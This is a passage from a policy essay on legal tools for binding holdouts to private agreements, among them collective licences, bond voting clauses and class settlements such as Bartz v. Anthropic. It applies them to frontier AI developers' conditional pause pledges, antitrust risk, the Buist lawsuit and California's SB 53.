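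Extending the Danish model to commercial training would be difficult. Wolters Kluwer points out that a licence under Article 12 is valid only in the country that adopts it, so a developer would need separate national licences. Spain proposed such a licence for training generative models in November 2024 and withdrew it two months later, after authors' organisations objected. The draft gave developers ten working days to stop using a work once its owner had opted out, but it included no method for removing the work from a finished model. Removal is easier from a tool that looks up documents, because its operator can delete the file.

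### Extending a labour agreement

Several European governments can extend a labour agreement to employers who never accepted it. In Germany, the union and the employers jointly ask the labour ministry to declare their agreement generally binding. The ministry must find that this is in the public interest and get the consent of a committee with three members from each side. Employers outside the agreement can comment in writing and at a public hearing, but they cannot opt out.

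Extension stops a competitor from profiting from other companies' restraint. If most bakeries in a region agree to pay €15 an hour, one that pays €12 can undercut them unless the agreement is extended to it. Extension can also protect established firms from cheaper newcomers. The economist Pedro Martins found that employment in a Portuguese industry fell by about 2 per cent on average after an extension, and by somewhat more in small firms.

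A government could extend a safety code to every domestic developer in the same way, but in the United States a government official would probably have to make the decision. A 1935 law let the producers of two-thirds of the country's coal and representatives of most miners jointly set maximum hours for the whole industry. The Supreme Court struck it down in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), partly because it gave some companies power over their competitors. Four years later the Court upheld a new law under which producers proposed minimum coal prices and a government commission made the final decision.

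### Letting a majority bind the rest

When a government cannot repay its bonds, most lenders may accept a loss because they expect to recover more than if they insisted on full payment. A fund that refuses can wait until the others have reduced their claims and then sue for everything it is owed. After Argentina defaulted in 2001, holders of about 93 per cent of the debt eventually exchanged their bonds for new ones worth far less. A few funds refused, and a New York judge barred Argentina from paying holders of the new bonds unless it paid the funds too. In 2016 Argentina agreed to pay the four largest funds about $4.65 billion.

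A voting clause prevents this by letting a majority, often holders of 75 per cent of the debt, bind every lender to new payment terms that the borrower proposes. If each bond issue votes separately, a fund can block the deal for a $200 million issue by buying slightly more than $50 million of it. In 2014 the International Capital Market Association, a trade body, published a clause that counts votes across all of a government's issues together. If the government owes $10 billion, the fund then needs more than $2.5 billion to block the deal. The clause protects the minority by requiring the borrower to make every lender the same offer.

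Argentina had voting clauses in its bonds when it restructured its debt again in 2020. Holders of about 94 per cent of the debt accepted, and the clauses raised the share exchanged to 99 per cent.

A lender whose bond has no such clause can still refuse. In 2012 the Greek parliament added a voting rule to existing bonds governed by Greek law, but it could not change bonds governed by foreign law. Holders of about €6 billion of the foreign-law bonds refused to exchange them, and Greece paid these holders in full.

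### The Google Books settlement

An American class settlement is a private agreement that a judge extends to people who took no part in it. A few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone with a similar claim. If they reach a deal, the other members of the class receive notice and can object, or opt out and keep the right to sue. The judge must then decide whether the deal is fair. If approved, it binds every member who did not opt out, including those who did nothing.

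Google and representatives of authors and publishers tried to use this procedure to create a licensing system. Google had scanned more than 12 million library books, and authors and publishers sued in 2005. Under the proposed settlement, Google would pay at least $45 million for books it had already scanned. It could also sell access to out-of-print books unless the copyright owners objected, and would give owners 63 per cent of the revenue. The arrangement resembled an extended collective licence, but no legislature had authorised it.

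Judge Denny Chin rejected the Google Books settlement in March 2011. The lawsuit was about scanning books and showing short extracts, but the settlement would have let Google sell whole books in future. It would have given Google an advantage over competitors that had not copied books without permission, since only Google would have had a licence for books whose owners could not be found. Chin thought Congress should decide who controls those books, not "private, self-interested parties". About 6,800 class members had opted out. He suggested that a scheme covering only owners who opted in would answer many of the objections.

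Rejecting the deal did not get the authors a better one. In 2013 Chin ruled that Google's scanning and its display of short extracts were fair use, and an appeals court agreed in 2015.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic* was much narrower. The court had already held that Anthropic could train models on books it had bought and scanned, but it had not excused the company for downloading books from two pirate libraries, according to the *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026) by Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser, which represented the class. The firms' list of eligible books contained 482,460 works.

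US copyright law usually sets damages at $750 to $30,000 per work when the owner does not prove an actual loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. Damages for the whole list could therefore have ranged from about $362 million to $72 billion, which gave both sides good reason to avoid a trial.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave the settlement final approval on 20 July 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 per work before costs and fees, and awards the lawyers less than they requested. Unclaimed shares go to the owners who filed claims. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes writer Courtney Milan's estimate that $3,127 would be left for each claimed work. If the publishing contract is still in force, the default for most books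 other than educational ones is an equal split between author and publisher, or about $1,560 each.

The official Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website gave the week of 23 November as the expected date for the first payments, about 70 per cent of each award. Anthropic went public that month, which made the last $450 million it owed to authors due within 30 days, according to Entangled Text's *Anthropic's $81.3 billion IPO makes the last $450 million owed to authors* (2026).

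In return, owners gave up claims that Anthropic had pirated and copied the listed books before 25 August 2025. They can still sue over the output of its models or anything it did on or after that date. The settlement does not affect books missing from the list, including many whose owners had not registered the copyright in time. Some objectors wanted it to include a licensing scheme, but the judge held that this was beyond its scope. Her decision avoided the main problem with Google Books, because the settlement compensates owners for past conduct and sets no terms for later use. The $3,000 is therefore not a market price for a licence to train on a book.

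Owners claimed 91.3 per cent of the listed works, an unusually high share for a class action. But about 40,000 works were neither claimed nor opted out, and their owners lost their legal claims without receiving any money. The judge relied on notices having apparently reached potential owners of 99.5 per cent of the works. She rejected nearly all late requests to opt out. One exception was the request from the Mexican novelist Laura Esquivel, who had suffered a stroke and could not understand the English notice.

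There were only 350 valid opt-outs, covering 1,802 works. Even at the maximum of $150,000 per work, those claims would total about $270 million, less than a fifth of the settlement. Anthropic could therefore settle with most owners and still afford to fight or pay the rest.

### The authors who sued

About a third of the writers who opted out had filed suits by July, according to Writer Beware. The journalist John Carreyrou and five other authors sued Anthropic and several other AI companies in December 2025. They argued that class settlements let companies dispose of valuable claims at "bargain-basement rates". A judge ruled that they must sue each company separately, Law360 reported in *Anthropic, Other Tech Giants Get Authors' Copyright Suit Split*.

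Anthropic argues that these authors sued too late. It says it disclosed its use of Books3, another pirated collection, in December 2021, more than three years before the suit (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Anthropic moves to dismiss John Carreyrou's lawsuit filed by 5 authors*). The two sides have agreed to private mediation by 14 June 2027, according to PayAuthors' *Joint filing* (2026).

A larger group of 100 authors, estates and publishers sued in June 2026. They allege that Anthropic also uploaded their books to other people through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users exchange pieces of a file. The court has set no trial date and will hold a conference in March 2028 to choose one, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Pitts sets the schedule in the opt-out authors' BitTorrent suit* (2026).

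An author who opts out and keeps the whole award needs only a 2.1 per cent chance of winning $150,000 to match the settlement's estimated $3,127, before legal costs. But the most common award in copyright cases is $750 per work, so an author who wins could still get less than the settlement would have paid. Opting out also affects co-owners. When the author Daniel Gilbert opted out, the publisher Wiley lost its own claim to a payment for his book.

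### What frontier developers could borrow

The same tools would work less well for a safety agreement. GEMA could sue Suno on the claim that Suno needed permission to use GEMA's songs, but developers that promise to delay a model have no comparable claim against a rival that promised nothing. These developers also cannot tolerate a few holdouts as easily as Anthropic can, because a single dangerous model may cause the harm they want to prevent.

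| Device | Who extends the agreement | Holdouts it reaches | Possible use for frontier safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extended collective licence | A society, under a statute | Silent owners | Little, since a developer could opt out |
| Extension of a labour agreement | A minister or ministry | Domestic competitors | Applying a safety code to every domestic developer |
| Bond voting clause | A majority of lenders | Lenders who want more money | Updating a safety agreement over one member's objection |
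| Class settlement | A judge | Silent owners | Paying for past harm, but not setting rules for new models |

An agreement would bind a developer that never signed it only if the government extended it to that developer. Otherwise, the members have to make signing more attractive or put developers that refuse at a disadvantage.

### A pledge that waits for enough signatures

A developer may be willing to pause only if its competitors do too. It can say so in a conditional pledge, which takes effect once a stated number of companies have signed.

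Suppose pausing would cost each of five developers $3 billion in lost revenue. Each company that pauses lowers the risk of an accident that would hurt the whole industry, which is worth $1 billion to each of the five. If *k* companies pause, each of them gains $(*k* − 3) billion, and each company that continues gains $*k* billion.

| Companies that pause | Gain for each that pauses | Gain for each that continues |
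|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | $0 |
| 1 | –$2 billion | $1 billion |
| 3 | $0 | $3 billion |
| 4 | $1 billion | $4 billion |
| 5 | $2 billion | – |

Each company is $2 billion better off continuing than pausing, whatever the others do, so without an agreement nobody pauses, although all five would gain if everyone did. A pledge that takes effect only if all five companies sign changes this. If four have signed, the fifth gets $2 billion by signing and nothing by refusing, because its refusal cancels the pause. Signing early is also safe, since a company gives up nothing until the rest have joined.

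If the pledge needs only four signatures, it can take effect despite one refusal, but each company would like to be the one left out. The outsider gains $4 billion, just as a patent owner who stays out of a patent pool can earn more than any member. Requiring all five signatures removes that temptation if one refusal would end the deal, but it also gives every company a veto. And one refusal may not end the deal, because the other four could still gain $1 billion each by signing a new pledge. A company that expects them to do so will refuse the original. An outsider would probably also win customers from the companies that paused, making refusal more tempting.

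Treaties have run into both problems. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 cannot take effect until 44 named countries ratify it, and several have not. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases needed ratification by countries responsible for 55 per cent of the industrialised world's 1990 emissions. After the United States withdrew, the treaty needed Russia's ratification, which came in 2004 after the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization. A party whose signature is decisive can therefore demand something in return.

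### The Anthropic Institute's conditions

*When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic's internal research body, the Anthropic Institute, contains a statement that resembles a conditional pledge. It says Anthropic expects it would slow or temporarily pause development if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. The essay argues that a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs, in more than one country, to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

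Each lab would need to verify that the others had stopped. In the five-company example, a company that signs and secretly continues gains as much as one that openly refuses. Anthropic considers training runs much easier to hide than missile silos, partly because the equipment also has ordinary uses. The essay points out that verification for earlier arms-control treaties took decades to build and says AI developers do not have that long.

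The statement is much weaker than the pledge in the example. Anthropic says only what it "expects" to do, and does not name the other companies or say how many must join. Another developer therefore cannot tell whether its own signature would bring about a pause. The proposal still improves on the 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, notes that tens of thousands of people signed but no lab paused, because none could be confident that the others would follow.

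An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai concludes that both the United States and China would have to take part. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the proposal as a form of arms control, which is a task for governments as much as for companies.

### What insurers, cloud providers and customers can demand

A developer that refuses to sign still needs other companies. Meta declined to sign the EU's Code of Practice, for example, but might find it harder to refuse the same terms from a large customer.

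Shipping has used insurance in this way. A group of mutual insurers covers about 90 per cent of the world's ocean-going tonnage, and a shipowner that fails an inspection can lose its cover. International treaties also require large oil tankers to carry proof of insurance, so a port can turn away a ship without it. The tankers that carry Russian oil in breach of sanctions often have doubtful insurance, and they keep sailing because some ports accept them. A frontier developer needs an insurer even less, because US federal law does not require insurance before a model's release and a rich company can cover many losses itself. An insurer's demand for outside testing would matter more if hospitals and banks bought only from insured developers.

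Cloud providers could require every developer that rents their computers to let an outsider test its models. This would reach many start-ups but not companies such as Google and Meta, which own large data centres. A developer could also move to a provider with looser terms. If the main providers agreed to refuse any developer that rejected testing, they would risk an antitrust case for organising a boycott.

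After the Rana Plaza factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, killing more than 1,100 people, over 200 clothing companies signed a binding accord on factory safety. The factories did not sign, but every member had to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs, so a factory could avoid the rules only by selling to companies outside the accord.

Governments, banks and hospitals could refuse to buy from developers that reject a safety agreement. If these customers provided 30 per cent of a holdout's $10 billion in annual revenue, losing them for a year would cost it $3 billion. That would be enough to discourage a release worth $2 billion but not one worth $5 billion.

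### Foreign developers and downloaded models

Commercial pressure can reach a foreign developer that wants customers abroad. A Chinese company that sells mainly in China and rents computers there has little to fear from an American bank or insurer. Governments have more leverage. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, banned members from trading in the restricted chemicals with countries outside the treaty. The ban helped persuade countries to join, as did affordable substitutes and money for poorer countries, and every member of the United Nations eventually did. Governments could similarly restrict trade in advanced chips or AI services, but a country with its own chips and a large home market could resist for longer.

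When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, hosting websites can refuse to distribute it and cloud providers can refuse to run it. But neither can retrieve copies that people have already downloaded, so an agreement has to reach the developer before the release.

The members could test verification before they need it. With permission from a small group, one developer would start an unannounced training run, and inspectors would try to find it. If the inspectors found only three of ten such runs, the members would know they could not yet trust a pause.

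The agreement would face a harder test if a capable developer refused to sign and released the kind of model the members were withholding. It would have survived that test if the members kept withholding their own models for months while losing customers. It would be stronger still if the outsider then accepted the same model tests as the members because an insurer or a large customer demanded them.

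## May frontier developers lawfully agree to slow down?

In the 1930s, American copyright law did not protect dress designs, so a manufacturer could legally copy a rival's new dress and sell the copy for less. The Fashion Originators' Guild of America, a group of clothing and textile manufacturers, responded with a private rule under which its members refused to sell to any shop that stocked copies. The Guild sent shoppers to look for copies, audited its members' books and ran tribunals to hear disputes. About 12,000 retailers agreed to cooperate, more than half of them because the Guild threatened to cut off their supply.

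The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered the Guild to stop, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in *Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941). The Court held that the commission could refuse to hear the Guild's evidence that copying did serious harm and that a boycott was a reasonable response. Even if copying had been illegal, manufacturers could not combine to punish it themselves. Justice Hugo Black described the Guild as "an extra-governmental agency" with its own rules and courts. Cloud providers that jointly cut off a developer for refusing safety tests would be doing something similar.

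The Supreme Court rejected safety as a defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society barred engineers from discussing fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer, which stopped clients from comparing prices. It argued that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers could not defend their rule by arguing that competition was too dangerous in their profession. The Court left room for professional rules that promote competition. A shared method of testing designs, for example, might help clients compare engineers.

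Neither decision clearly rules out an agreement to slow AI development. The Guild was protecting its members' sales, and the engineers' ban applied to every project, dangerous or not. But both groups claimed to be preventing a harm the law did not address, and the Court weighed neither harm against the loss of competition.

### Coordinated pausing

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a narrower restraint in *Coordinated pausing* (2023), under which developers stop work only after a model fails a test. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, sets out the scheme's five steps:

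1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it. The developer also pauses the development and release of similar models and publishes no related research.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause their own similar models and related publications.
4. The developers investigate the capability and put precautions in place.
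5. They resume work only when they have met certain safety thresholds.

Suppose company A's new model gives usable instructions for making a virus more contagious. A stops work on it, which is an ordinary safety decision. Under their agreement, company B must also stop developing a similar model, even though B's model has not failed any test. B's stop raises the antitrust problem, because B is withholding a product on account of a competitor's test result.

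Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of the scheme. In the loosest, nobody promises anything, and B pauses only because of public pressure. Felstead, a policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, sees little legal danger in this version because section 1 of the Sherman Act requires an agreement, and companies may watch one another and independently make the same decision. But without an agreement, B is also free to carry on.

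A formal agreement to pause is much riskier. The developers would sign a contract to commission outside tests, tell one another about failures and stop work until they met agreed thresholds. A court could see this as competitors agreeing to restrict supply, which American law ordinarily treats as illegal per se.

In another version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, who tells all of them to pause when one model fails. Felstead considers this easier to defend, especially if the auditor is independent and has no discretion over the results. But one company's failure still halts another's product, and a court may find a joint agreement despite the separate contracts. In 2000 an appeals court held that Toys "R" Us had organised a boycott by persuading toy manufacturers to restrict what they sold to discount warehouses, each on condition that its competitors did the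 same. For the same reason, a pledge to pause once enough rivals have signed would be hard to present as an independent decision.

The fourth version replaces the agreement with a legal requirement to pause, and companies that obey a law are not conspiring.

In his June 2026 article on whether labs can lawfully pause, Felstead points out that the features that make a pause work also help plaintiffs prove there was an agreement. Plaintiffs in cartel cases often have to infer a secret deal from phone records and matching prices. A well-designed pause would give them a signed commitment, notices of failed tests, inspection reports and a list of penalties. Without those features, the developers would be safer in court but could not tell whether their competitors had stopped.

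Developers would have a better chance under the rule of reason, but *Professional Engineers* might still prevent a judge from counting safety in their favour. The blanket licence in *BMI v. CBS* gave customers a product that no songwriter could offer alone, whereas a pause takes products away. Felstead thinks a court might still be more lenient about AI, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. Unlike buyers of engineering services, who could choose a more expensive engineer, these bystanders cannot pay a developer to be more careful.

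### The September proposals

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together and put more work into safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly expressed agreement the same day, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Amodei had foreseen the antitrust problem and wrote that the government did not need to take part in the companies' discussions but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

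A waiver for conversations would do little to enable a slowdown. It would let engineers from rival companies discuss a dangerous capability, but it might not protect them if they then agreed to delay their models. Law360 later reported that companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a much broader exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

Altman said two days after the essay that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or legislation. The next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). In his full statement, Altman welcomed consistent federal safety requirements and said OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without new law, which falls short of a promise to slow down.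 Companies can do much of that work, such as comparing test methods, without delaying anything.

### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California on 18 September. They hope to represent paying users of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini nationwide. They argue that subscribers get less for their money if the main rivals agree to improve their products more slowly than competition would require. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

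The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements and press reports. It treats Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance, and it describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan). The plaintiffs also cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

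An agreement does not have to be secret or in writing to break the law. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent the same demands to eight film distributors in a letter that named them all. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement among the distributors from their conduct. Lehane's statement may be the plaintiffs' best evidence, because it suggests that the companies did more than endorse an essay.

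The plaintiffs still have to show what the companies agreed to. The public statements named no model to delay, no date and no test that would trigger a pause. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), a complaint must contain facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough on its own. The companies can argue that Amodei asked for permission because they had not yet coordinated, and that Lehane was describing joint safety work.

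The companies can also argue that much of what they said was lobbying. Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, competitors may jointly ask the government for new rules, even rules that would hurt their rivals. Huamani reports that the plaintiffs don't object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption, or to any company slowing down on its own. Their case therefore depends on distinguishing a private agreement from the public campaign the same executives were running that week.

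Proving a loss would be difficult too, because the plaintiffs would have to show how quickly the products would have improved without the alleged agreement. Suppose they convinced a jury that a slowdown had cut the value of a $20 monthly subscription by 5 per cent for six months. Each subscriber would have lost $6, so 10 million subscribers would have lost $60 million. Trebling would raise that to $180 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one defendant. Companies of this size could pay that, but an injunction against coordinating, or an order to hand over internal messages about the September talks, might worry them more.

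The plaintiffs' lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, said AI "could kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies made up the danger. Rowley and Amodei both warn of catastrophe but disagree about whether companies can be trusted to prevent it together.

The court does not appear to have ruled by early December on whether the case can go ahead.

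### How officials responded

American officials have been hostile to the waiver. Godoy reported that on the day Lehane spoke, the FTC's Andrew Ferguson said "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of the companies' requests, which he thinks would protect incumbents. President Trump rejected the call for regulation and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy". Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican critic of large technology companies, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption.

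Congress had been more receptive earlier in the year. According to Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defense policy bill before negotiations moved on. The exemption had not become law when the subscribers sued.

Ferguson may be more open to guidance. In 2000 the FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on collaborations between competitors, which they withdrew in December 2024. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against withdrawing them, according to *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026). The guidelines included "safety zones" for agreements that the agencies would normally leave alone. One covered companies with a combined market share of 20 per cent or less. Another covered joint research if at least three independent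 research efforts could compete with it. The leading AI developers would probably not have qualified for either, because their combined market share would have been too large and too few competing research efforts would have remained outside the agreement.

The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on AI safety. The agencies were still working on the guidelines in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026), and do not appear to have published them. In June, a senior official, Stanley Woodward, took direct control of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division without Senate consultation, according to Law360's *Woodward Running DOJ Antitrust Division Alarms Observers*.

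The European Commission does not appear to have commented on the September proposals. Article 101 of the EU treaty prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required.

But the Commission has also allowed companies to withdraw products together. In 1999 it approved an agreement under which most European manufacturers of washing machines stopped making their least efficient models. It counted the environmental benefit to society as well as the savings on electricity bills. Developers could make a similar argument for a pause, if they could show that a milder agreement would not work and that enough competition would remain. They would need much better numbers than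 they have now, because the chance of a catastrophe is far harder to measure than a washing machine's electricity use.

### The argument over a waiver

Supporters of a waiver argue that no developer can pause alone without losing ground to rivals, and that current law may forbid an agreement to pause together. Felstead adds that legal uncertainty can prevent cooperation even when the companies would eventually win in court. A company's lawyers have to consider years of litigation, treble damages and suits by state attorneys general, who need not follow federal policy. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public. Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been the reason, though the companies also had trade secrets to protect.

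Opponents of such an agreement can cite the Justice Department suit that American car manufacturers settled in 1969, which accused them of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce smog. Companies that agree to slow down may also delay the work that makes their products safer. An AI developer might use a pause for safety research, or it might save the money and stop worrying about its rivals.

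Critics of the companies come from both parties. Lina Khan, a Democrat who chaired the FTC before Ferguson, dismissed the September accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure," according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). She wants Congress to act instead.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, collects answers from a panel of antitrust experts that includes former senior enforcers. Most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would help. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that if safety could justify a loss of competition, officials would soon be asked to weigh many other social goals. At least one was willing to accept an exemption.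 The Chamber represents businesses, and it quoted the experts anonymously without saying how many took each position.

These experts have a good case on testing and sharing information. Those activities are probably lawful already, and companies mainly need reassurance. Guidance would help less with a pause, because the agencies cannot stop a subscriber from suing.

### Routes to clearance

Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the waiver debate suggests. The table compares four possible routes.

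| Route | What it could cover | Protection it offers | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | Any proposed agreement, including a pause | A statement of whether the Justice Department intends to sue | Private plaintiffs and states can still sue |
| Cooperative research statute | Joint research and testing under a contract | Rule of reason, and no treble damages if the companies notify the agencies | Excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products |
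| Standards body | Shared tests and technical standards | The same protection for the body itself | Does not extend to its members |
| Legal mandate | A pause at a threshold set by law | Obeying the law is not a conspiracy | Needs legislation |

Companies can get an answer about a specific pause most quickly by asking the Justice Department for a business review. They would send it their draft agreement, and the department could say that it does not intend to sue, say that it will, or decline to answer. MPEG LA got a favourable letter for its video patent pool in 1997. Officials can also speed up the process when they want to. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the antitrust agencies aimed to answer urgent health requests within seven days. But the department can change its mind later, and Felstead suspects that AI companies have not applied because a refusal to answer would leave them worse off.

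Informal encouragement from the White House would offer even less protection. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved of their scheme to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had not authorised the officials to grant it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and expanded in 1993, suits joint testing well. If OpenAI and Anthropic signed a contract to develop a test for dangerous biological knowledge, a court would have to judge it under the rule of reason. If the companies properly notified the agencies, the $180 million award in the earlier example would fall to $60 million. The statute does not protect agreements that restrict what members sell, and it excludes most limits on their other research. Felstead proposes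 amending it to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, are temporary, and are open to review.

Companies have also abused standards bodies. In the 1980s, manufacturers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join an American fire-safety association and vote against approving plastic conduit. The proposal to approve it failed by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the steel manufacturers had no antitrust immunity, even though they presented their objections as a matter of safety. A body that sets tests for AI models would need rules to stop the largest developers from packing a vote this way.

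Only the fourth route, a statutory duty to stop at a dangerous threshold, fully removes the antitrust problem. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November plan for legislation would also rely on government power to halt risky training.

The Defense Production Act lets the president arrange voluntary agreements with industry for national defense, and it gives companies that follow them a defense against antitrust claims. Officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment. But the president would have to sponsor a slowdown agreement, and Trump has rejected calls to restrain AI.

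### From sharing warnings to fixing release dates

Developers can do many things together without risking a case like *Buist*. The ranking below draws largely on Felstead's work, but no court has tested most of it on AI companies.

| Joint act | Antitrust risk | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Asking Congress for safety rules | Very low | The law protects joint lobbying |
| Warning one another about attacks and accidents | Low | Each company still decides how to respond |
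| Testing one another's released models | Low | The results need not affect anyone's sales |
| Testing one another's unreleased models | Moderate | Competitors could learn about future products |
| Requiring every member's model to pass the same test | Moderate | The test could shut out smaller rivals |
| Pausing when a shared auditor reports a failure | High | One company's result stops another's product |
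| Signing a mutual pact to pause | Very high | Competitors promise to restrict supply |
| Fixing release dates or prices | Almost certainly illegal | The agreement replaces competition directly |

Companies have the clearest legal protection when they share information about cyberattacks. Under a 2015 statute, they do not violate antitrust law by exchanging details of cyber threats and defences. The statute is temporary and lapsed for several weeks in 2025 before Congress renewed it, so companies relying on it need to check that it is still in force. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for sharing information and assistance on risks from frontier models. Felstead supports the idea. The exemption would protect a developer that warned its rivals about a model's ability to deceive testers, but probably not an agreement among all developers to withhold such models.

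The purpose of an agreement may matter less than its terms. If two developers agreed not to sell their safest models below a certain price, they would be fixing prices even if they spent all the extra revenue on safety research. They would also be in legal trouble if they agreed that one would serve businesses and the other consumers, even if they aimed to avoid a dangerous race.

OpenAI's charter shows how a unilateral promise could become an agreement between competitors. The company says that if a careful, like-minded project gets close to building AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the other project would presumably have to accept the assistance, and the two companies might then have an agreement that removes a competitor from the market.

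### What would settle the matter

A ruling in *Buist* could leave open whether developers may lawfully agree to slow down. If the judge dismissed the case because public statements do not amount to an agreement, developers would still not know whether they could sign one. Letting the case proceed would mean only that the plaintiffs had alleged enough to continue. The most useful ruling would address a pact with actual terms. It would decide whether the per se rule applies and, if not, whether a reduced risk of catastrophe can count as a benefit despite *Professional Engineers*.

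The companies could get a partial answer sooner by sending the Justice Department a complete draft of their agreement. The draft would name the tests and the auditor, limit the pause to models with the dangerous capability, and end it on a set date unless the auditor finds that the danger remains. It would also let small developers join on the same terms and forbid any discussion of prices or customers. A favourable letter from the department would show that federal enforcers distinguish such a pause from an ordinary cartel. The letter would not bind the courts, so a cautious developer might still want Congress to protect such agreements from private suits before it signed one.

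## What happens to private agreements when law arrives?

Congress could protect a safety pact between companies from antitrust suits. Legislators can also copy a private agreement's text into a statute, attach legal benefits to it, or replace it with their own terms. A private agreement can influence the law even before a legislature votes. A judge may conclude that a market exists because cautious companies have bought licences, and campaigners who find a pledge convincing may decide that a statute is no longer worth fighting for.

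### From safety frameworks to SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In September 2025 California turned the Seoul promise to publish a safety framework into a legal duty for the largest developers. The California Legislature's *SB 53* requires a large frontier developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" such a framework. A developer counts as large if it has more than $500 million in annual revenue and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Governor Gavin Newsom, who had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier, called the new law a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

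Each company still sets its own limits, but a large developer that ignores its published framework can now face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. It must also update the framework every year and report its assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. Developers normally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and they may not punish employees who warn of serious dangers.

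An earlier draft of the California bill would have required independent third parties to audit large developers every year, according to a summary by LegiPlex, a bill-tracking service. A later analysis by the California Legislature lists frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protections, but no audits. California can therefore punish a company for breaking its framework, but will often depend on the company itself or a whistleblower to reveal the breach. The $1 million penalty is also small for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, which takes in that amount about every 53 minutes.

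Making a promise enforceable can encourage companies to promise less. A developer that commits in its framework to stop training at some threshold now risks a penalty if it carries on, but it can avoid that risk by promising only to consider stopping. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect in January 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. It gave other reasons, and there is no evidence that the statute caused the change. The statute didn't prevent it either, because a company may rewrite its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change within 30 days.

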